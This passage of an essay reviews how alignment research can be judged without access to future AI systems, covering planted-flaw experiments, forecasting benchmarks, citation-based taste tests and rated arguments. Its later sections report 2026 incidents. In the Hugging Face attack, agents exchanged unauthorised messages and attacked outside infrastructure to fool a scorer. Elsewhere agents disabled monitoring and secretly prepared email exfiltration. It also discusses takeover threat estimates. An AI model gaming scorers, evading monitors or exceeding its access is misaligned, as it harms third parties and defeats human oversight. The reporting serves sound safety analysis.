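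These experiments can mislead in three ways, and researchers' chances of noticing differ a good deal among them.

A stand-in may differ from the target in a way that matters. Researchers can look for such differences by varying details that should make no difference. The *Lottery* experiments varied the training method and produced a clear warning, while Chen and colleagues varied the size of the model and got a reassuring result. But researchers can only vary the systems they have, and every model in these studies was on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the Before side, where people can still correct the AI.

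Researchers, or AI agents working for them, may also optimise a stand-in until it stops tracking what it stood for. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it as a target. One example is Anthropic's earlier attempt to train away blackmail with scenarios that resembled the test. Another is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that three remedies suppress the problem on the standard test, but that it returns when a prompt resembles the original bad training data.

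Luck can have a similar effect without anybody cheating. If 150 methods are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method will look, on average, about 8 points better than it is. In Chen's study, the researchers later confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score.

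People can usually detect this kind of failure today by scoring the method on a test that played no part in developing it. A test no longer serves this purpose once it has been used to choose a method. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which method to examine further, so they needed the Petri audit as a fresh check. In the same study, versions of Claude did the research, monitored it for cheating, ran the audits and judged them. If those versions share a blind spot, a fresh test may not reveal it. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model poses little significant risk of this kind. An outsider would need to know a lot about the model's training to check that claim.

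The remaining danger is that the tested model reacts to the test. Researchers can notice this now because models often write down their suspicions, and tools can sometimes find the ones they don't write down. Both methods could become less reliable. The digest of research from May and June also reports that when training data describes how developers monitor or test models, the resulting models evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. Developers regularly publish such descriptions, and later models may learn from them. This danger is also the most likely to grow as models become more capable, since they should get better at spotting artificial situations.

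Of the gaps between the stand-ins and the target, the one between planted and natural flaws looks the easiest to measure soon. Developers have earlier versions of their models with natural flaws, such as a tendency to cheat on programming tasks or lie about having finished them. They could give such a model to auditors who don't know about the flaw and see whether the tools that did best on planted flaws do best again. The best-known flaws wouldn't work, because auditors have read about them, but companies must have others they haven't made public. If the rankings of the tools matched, the case against model organisms would be weaker. The test would cover only flaws that somebody had already noticed, so it would reveal little about flaws that a model had concealed.

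## Whether predictions and expert judgement can stand in for results

Researchers could score the judgement of a person or AI model, instead of using experiments with planted flaws and weak teachers to score a method. If the person or model has a good record on questions that people can already answer, it may be reasonable to trust their judgement on choices nobody can check yet. The question would then be whether those who judge today's experiments well also judge well about a superintelligence, rather than whether a result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 will hold for one.

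### Guessing which idea will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this skill. Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and the judge has to say which one did better on more of the benchmarks. Both ideas come from the results of a single paper, because different papers often use different settings. In each of the 1,585 test questions, at least one idea was newer than June 2024, when the training data of GPT-4.1, the AI model they used, ended.

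They also recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing to answer 45 of the questions. Five who knew the topic answered each question, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right on 22. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older comparisons and given a tool that looked up earlier papers, got 29 right. On the full set it scored 77%, while the same model without that training was right about half the time.

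With 45 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experts may be somewhat better than chance. Each expert agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and if five people voted by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. So the experts seem to have shared only a little judgement, and what they shared didn't help them predict better. Ideas with a lot of mathematics in them often misled them.

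A harder test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's study, spending about a hundred hours on each. The trained model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the standard method in 21 of the 33 cases that weren't ties. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results can match or beat the strongest general models at similar predictions, though errors in the leaderboards may carry over into the training data.

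Alignment researchers make dozens of smaller predictions while they wait to test the large one about future AI systems, and they could score the smaller ones against experimental results. This kind of test is useful for exposing careless judgement because the answers come from experiments rather than opinion. A researcher who is right 60% of the time would need to make roughly 200 predictions before colleagues had a good chance of distinguishing her from someone guessing at random. At nine minutes each, that would take about 30 hours. If she did no better than chance at predicting which detector works on next month's model, her confidence about detectors for a superintelligence would deserve less weight.

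An AI with a good record of predicting test results may still be a poor judge of whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that show whether a model is honest. They point out that the AI would learn how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty reliably, the AI's judgement won't be reliable either. For example, an AI trained to predict Anthropic's blackmail scores could have learned to favour training models on scenarios similar to the test, although that training produced only a narrow improvement.

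### Counting citations

Some researchers treat a paper's later uptake as its result. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, scores a judge on how well it predicts *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Its researchers started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept 38 that proposed improvements to the training algorithm. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then chose between pairs of ideas, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

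Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at predicting papers' citation velocity, even when told to consider only citations. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The researchers concluded that these models didn't have superhuman taste, but they had no human scores for comparison. They also worried that citation velocity might mostly reflect a team's prestige or computing power, and that published papers mostly describe ideas that worked.

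Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results with the same kind of score. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the one with far more citations. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when their order was reversed. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, later than any in its training data, and training still helped when both papers in a pair had links to the same academic.

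The two studies' results probably differ partly because the judges had different information. Tong's models read titles and abstracts, which usually report the findings. A model given the findings can judge how people will receive them, but a researcher choosing a project has to judge without them. Tong and colleagues also chose pairs of papers with a large gap in citations and tested across many fields, while TastyBench required a full ranking of papers on one narrow subject.

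Tong's model was trained on citations, but without further training it also picked the paper with the better review scores at the ICLR conference 88.5% of the time, and the one that got more attention online 86.3% of the time. All three measure what a community thinks of a paper, so it isn't surprising that they go together. Tong and colleagues defend using them by citing David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. In most sciences, later results help to show who the qualified judges are, but alignment has no such results from the future AI systems it is concerned with. A judge trained on citations in early 2024 would probably have favoured work on sparse autoencoders, which many researchers were then excited about.

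Citations can still show whether a researcher understands what colleagues find useful. A project that nobody else can build on is often a poor choice, and someone who can't predict which papers others will use may not know the field well. But anyone who backs an approach that others undervalue, as Chris Olah did with interpretability, gets a lower score.

Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, though, and in Si's study the AI's lead disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

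### Rating arguments that have no answer key

Many choices in alignment research depend on judging arguments, such as whether Christiano's vault story gives a good reason to reject a training method. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to score judgement on questions like these. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody can realistically find out the true answer, there is no agreed method for settling it, and debate can still make progress. They thought that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is right might still agree on whether an objection to it is good, especially if they know what the objection is replying to.

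One example in the dataset is a mock proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 because the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave 0.95 or more to another critic's objection that the second premise already assumes her moral beliefs are true.

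The dataset has 951 such critiques, on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Raters judge how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether the critique's claims are correct and how clear it is, and then give an overall score. To see how much agreement this produces, at least four people rated the same 52 critiques separately and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a score only in response to a point about the argument, not because others disagreed.

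The average gap between each rater's scores and the group's final average fell from 0.08–0.13 before the discussion to 0.06–0.07 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needed. Only three large ones remained, including one about how convincing an imagined example was. The raters nearly agreed on the strength of a critique even when they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

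The dataset's raters agreed more closely than the TASTE judges did, but they had hours and a detailed guide, while the TASTE judges had a few minutes per proposal. The raters' agreement also looks slightly better than it is because each person's own score is part of the average. In August 2026 the four main raters all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so they may share assumptions that outsiders would question. One of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique, and the dataset ranks AI models against her ratings. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models that Cooper and colleagues tested, was about 0.17 away from the final average on the shared critiques.

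Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests of this kind into one benchmark score in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They want AIs to help people plan for risks from AI, and experiments give no practical feedback on many of the tasks involved.

Agreement about an argument can be real progress. If two researchers both think an objection fails, they can stop arguing about it, and if they find that they have read it differently, they can quickly clear that up. But they could give the story about the vault the same high rating and still disagree about how likely a real AI is to behave that way. Rating arguments separately from conclusions makes agreement easier partly because researchers don't have to settle that question.

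### Questions that somebody can already answer

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of practice problem with known answers. One kind uses questions that are hard for a novice to judge but easy for a specialist, such as whether a chemist's interpretation of an experiment is sound. Researchers could give novices some form of help, such as a debate between two AIs, and use the specialist's answer to see whether the novices' judgement improves. The novices stand in for people who have to judge the work of a more capable AI.

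The other kind uses research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so the model has not seen them. Researchers could give the model the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project, ask it to continue, and compare its decisions with what the human team did and found. They could also ask novices and AI agents to reach the project's results together, and vary how they divide the work. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one group hide errors in papers and another search for them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error reviewers miss.

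These tests would measure research judgement better than citations do, because a bad decision in the middle of a project often has visible effects by the end. They could show, for example, that AI help makes novices more confident but no more accurate. A form of help that fails even these tests would be a poor choice for supervising a superintelligence.

Success would be harder to interpret. A novice could in principle learn what a specialist knows, but a more capable AI might know things that no person does, like the AI guarding the vault in Christiano's thought experiment. Finished projects also produced results only on systems that existed at the time. The newest models' training data includes nearly everything published, so researchers could use only projects from the last few months. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with older training data so that more projects qualify,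 but then the results would have to carry over to stronger models.

### Whether good work is easier to recognise than to produce

Plans to have AIs do alignment research usually rely on people being able to tell good work from bad. Jan Leike has argued since at least 2022 that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. A computer can check the two prime factors of a large number in a moment by multiplying them, but finding them can take years. Similarly, people can read a paper in hours when the research behind it took months. If alignment is like this, people can leave much of the work to AIs and judge the results. Christiano made a similar point in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that checking is much easier than doing in almost every area of research and development.

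John Wentworth answered that problems with easy checks give people the impression that checking a solution is easier than finding one. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. He also gave the example of a fusion generator built in a garage, where seeing that it works doesn't show that it is safe.

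In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't foresee everything that a plan from a more knowledgeable AI would do, because the plan's value would come from something the AI had worked out and people hadn't. He also wrote that the alignment field had no way to recognise real progress if it happened. If he is right, people already have trouble judging alignment papers, well before superintelligence.

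People in this argument are partly talking about different kinds of work. Experts in Wen's study did no better than chance at recognising a good idea from its description. NeurIPS reviewers, who could see results, would agree about which of two papers was better roughly two-thirds of the time. Mathematicians hardly disagree about whether a proof is correct when a computer can check it. People recognise good work more easily when they have more evidence, and a finished alignment paper still lacks the most important evidence, a test on the target system. Leike's claim therefore looks strong for code and experiments, and weakest for judging what those experiments imply about that system.

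Even if research is easier to judge than to produce, expert judgement may not be a good enough substitute for results. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of sound papers and 10% of flawed ones. If half of the submissions are sound, 90% of the accepted papers will be sound. If AIs then submit so many flawed papers that only 5% of submissions are sound, about two-thirds of the accepted papers will be flawed, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

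They might not stay as good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AIs may also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. Their example is an AI that tests another model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model can work out that it is being tested. A reviewer checking the statistics could easily miss the file name.

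Leike's plan to hand the research to AIs at roughly human level avoids Yudkowsky's objection for a while. But even a human-level AI would have to make the judgements that human experts disagree about, and anyone training it would need a way to reward the right judgements.

### What a trained judge inherits

The obvious way is to reward an AI for agreeing with experts. Baig and colleagues score models on TASTE by this standard because they have no better one. A small calculation shows what the score leaves out. Let *e* be the share of choices about the target system that the experts get right, and *a* the share on which the AI agrees with them. If the AI's departures from the experts have nothing to do with who is right, then

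AI's share of right choices = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If the experts are right 60% of the time and the AI agrees with them 77% of the time, the AI will be right about 55% of the time. Perfect agreement would bring it to 60%. If the experts do no better than chance, neither will the AI, however often it agrees with them. Nobody can yet measure how often the experts are right.

An AI trained on many experts' judgements could do better than its teachers if their errors are independent, because it might learn something like the majority view. If five experts are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the experts share. If nearly all of them wrongly assume that future AIs will reason in words people can read, the AI will learn to favour projects that depend on that assumption, and it would be scored lower for pointing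 out the mistake.

Some of the models in TASTE seem to have picked up people's habits instead of learning to judge. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' preferences, the models often justified their choices by citing the techniques particular researchers liked. This made some models agree with the researchers more and others less.

Training an AI on experimental outcomes avoids teaching it to copy experts' opinions. Bowkis and colleagues think this might work if researchers understood well enough how an AI's skills carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. Otherwise, researchers would still need a better way to judge the harder tasks, which was the original problem.

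A system that copies people's judgements can still help them see where they differ. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals. The paper's system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality, and uses the same ratings for every researcher. It then estimates how much weight each researcher puts on each criterion, with extra rules for judgements that fixed weights don't capture. It could reproduce cases in which two researchers made opposite choices about the same pair, for example because one cared more about novelty and the other about generality.

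Something similar could help with the TASTE disagreements that might have been about either priorities or facts. If two alignment researchers accept the same ratings and still choose differently, they disagree about priorities. But Fan's system assumes that they accept the same ratings, so it can't detect when they don't. A researcher who expects future AIs to hide their reasoning would rate a monitoring project as less important than a colleague who doesn't, and the system would treat this as a difference in taste. To find such cases, the researchers would have to rate the proposals themselves and say what they expect future AIs to be like. The ratings are also easier to get right in quantum research. Fan and colleagues improve theirs during training with evidence that appeared after each proposal, such as later papers and how other researchers received the work. For an alignment proposal,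 that evidence would show what other researchers thought of it, but not whether it helped with the target AI system.

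## Whether the systems that matter have already arrived

Researchers need stand-ins and expert judgement only because the target system doesn't exist yet. By December 2026, it was less obvious that the system didn't exist than it had been a year earlier, because AI agents had escaped their developers' control several times. Even before that, some researchers had argued that current models were so close to the systems people worry about that the hard part of alignment was over.

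### Reasons to think the hard part is over

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he expected current strategies to be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

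Garriga-Alonso thinks models learn a good understanding of human values from human writing, before anyone tries to teach them values. As recently as 2019, leading AI researchers were debating whether a machine could acquire such an understanding. He also thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their failures. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are so expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far got better smoothly. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected and is hopeful about using trusted weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones.

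*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, starts from the idea, shared by Jan Leike, of handing alignment research to AIs. People would first need an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a person a year. They would then ask it to build a successor that is reliable on two-year projects, and so on, so that each AI only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. Many copies of the weaker AI could work together to score the stronger one, and could also set it problems they already have the answers to, such as forecasts of past events.

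One commenter objected that this assumes the solution at the first step. Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour, and developers can catch it there because another program can check for tampering. Nobody has a similar check for whether a change to an AI makes its successor more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. The reply was that developers only need good behaviour on year-long research tasks to carry over to similar tasks. People might be able to test that claim within a few years, which at least narrows the dispute.

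Other researchers, including Leike, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, accept much of the good news but not the conclusion. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that many methods would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that he expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong.

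Garriga-Alonso could be right about the models of early 2026 and Scher right about superintelligence, but they would still disagree about how much evidence those models provide about superintelligence. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple also reached their conclusions months before the most serious failure so far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic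 scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer was simpler than they believed, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The attack is evidence against the idea that a model which understands human values will mostly act on them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. As the attack grew, 533 agents were using the message board. More than 90% of them soon took part, although a few refused.

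This kind of failure should also bring people's views closer together. Suppose researchers A and B, from the earlier illustration, are 80% and 20% confident that current training keeps agents within their instructions. One clear failure lowers A's confidence to 35% and B's to 12%, which cuts the gap from 60 points to 23.

A defender of current training can answer that this was an unusual test. The main model was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models became over 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 2% of 30,000 agents would attack without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction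 would still leave about six, and in July a single agent started the message board that the others joined.

Garriga-Alonso's argument also depends on developers learning from their failures. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to clear the message board, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The attack followed within days. OpenAI had experienced a harmless version of the failure about six weeks before the attack and had not yet learned from it.

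OpenAI usually monitors what its models write while they reason, but it had not switched these monitors on for the July tests, so the attack didn't test them. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring, so the estimate is partly based on a case it had already studied. According to *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026), agents at the company switched off one of its safeguards in October. Replaying old records would not reveal this kind of failure.

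The attack gives no evidence about most disputes between schools of alignment research. Suppose one researcher backs reverse-engineering and another backs debate between AIs. As far as OpenAI has reported, neither method was controlling the July agents. The attack was equally likely whichever researcher is right about the target system, so it should not change the odds between them.

The attack could still help to measure transfer, because it shows what the model at its centre did in a case that mattered. To compare that behaviour with a proxy, someone would have to run the usual alignment tests on the same model and see whether they gave any warning. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

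The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more often as one training run went on. It suspects that training had rewarded such behaviour, and that agents trained to cooperate on some tasks had started to do so on others. But the evidence is a pattern in one company's records rather than an experiment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the testing organisation where two of the investigators work, thinks that to find the cause, outsiders would need to rerun the models, search the training data, and ideally retrain without parts of it to see whether the behaviour disappears.

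The investigators also had to rely on AI analysis they couldn't fully check, a problem people tend to expect only from future AI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and couldn't read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors but still had to defer to it, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They think a person with enough time would have done better, so they needed the AI's help because there was too much to read, not because it was cleverer than they were.

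### Other failures in 2026

Anthropic also had incidents. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026). This is evidence that the problem is not specific to OpenAI's training, but it doesn't show whose training is better, because the two companies ran different tests on different numbers of agents. The misconfiguration also makes the breaches hard to interpret. If a model mistook a real organisation for a simulated one, it may have been doing what it thought the test required, in which case the test was mainly at fault.

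In September, Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. People who trust testing before release can count this as a success, since a test on the actual model changed a decision. OpenAI would have learned less from a pass, because models sometimes recognise tests. It is unclear from the decision whether the new alignment training OpenAI had announced in August had failed or had not yet been applied to this model. By mid-November, Inc. Russia (2026) was reporting that the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

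A smaller incident from the autumn suggests how safety training could cause a new problem. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but it isn't sure. If that is the cause, the incident is rare evidence about a particular safety method. Confirming it would take the kind of retraining experiment that METR wants.

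The number of failures is harder to use. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure rules. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over what his office calls at least 80 cyber incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations, and quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has found the same problem. Calculating a failure rate from the 80 incidents would require knowing how many tests the company ran. The incidents also may not be 80 independent tests of current training, since many of the agents may have shared a model or a flaw in their surroundings.

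### Failures with a second chance

All of these failures were recoverable, because people could stop the agents, repair the damage and change what they did next. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure after which nobody can do any of this.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then the agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI could still shut them down, perhaps partly because they weren't trying to prevent it. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents altered some of their own records but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The attack therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI could have corrected agents that tried to resist.

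Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the distance to that case is shrinking quickly. She began the investigation expecting a few separate escapes by agents looking for answers, but came to think the attack was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating seen six months earlier to an AI takeover. If agents became more ambitious and deceptive by a similar amount again, she thinks they might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. Researchers could test this capability under controlled conditions, but successful hidden operations would be hard to count. She doubts there will be another warning this clear.

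Christiano (2026) reached a similar view in lectures he gave in November, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argued that the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. He now sees a high risk of a takeover within three years.

Others doubt that the attack was a step towards anything of the kind. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully describes software as if it were a person. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to finish their tasks, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. That might well have prevented this attack, but useful agents need access to other systems, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem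 is getting harder* (2026) don't think better security will be enough as agents become more capable. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to hurt one another, and the attack gives him little reason to change his mind.

The two readings imply different future failures. If the agents were only persistent, training them to stop when a task is impossible should remove most of the problem. If training also produces agents that care about scores enough to deceive people, some will learn to hide their cheating. Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Researchers can study this on current models, although a model that hid its cheating perfectly would look the same as one that had stopped.

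### Who changed course

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a July column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. But over the following month, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and held back its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in many more experiments. It is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents.

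These are mostly methods OpenAI already used, applied more widely. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a report from the same month written for the campaign group ControlAI, points the other way. It relays a Financial Times story that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreement partly to political pressure. One of the four, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models while they are being trained. This work could produce better evidence about rival methods than any of the incidents did, because outsiders would be testing particular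 methods on the newest models. According to Inc. Russia, however, Apollo can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

Individual researchers have changed their public statements more visibly than their research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development. Cotra publicly listed five things she had got wrong. Christiano wants developers to slow down, but he still leads the Alignment Research Center, which is still working on theory as a backup in case current methods fail.

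No well-known alignment researcher appears to have publicly switched research programmes because of the 2026 failures. Only five months have passed, and some people may have changed their plans without announcing it. Careers and funding could also be discouraging people from changing direction. But the failures gave most researchers little reason to switch. Unlike the experiments that turned Google DeepMind's team away from sparse autoencoders, nothing that happened in July compared one school's methods with another's.
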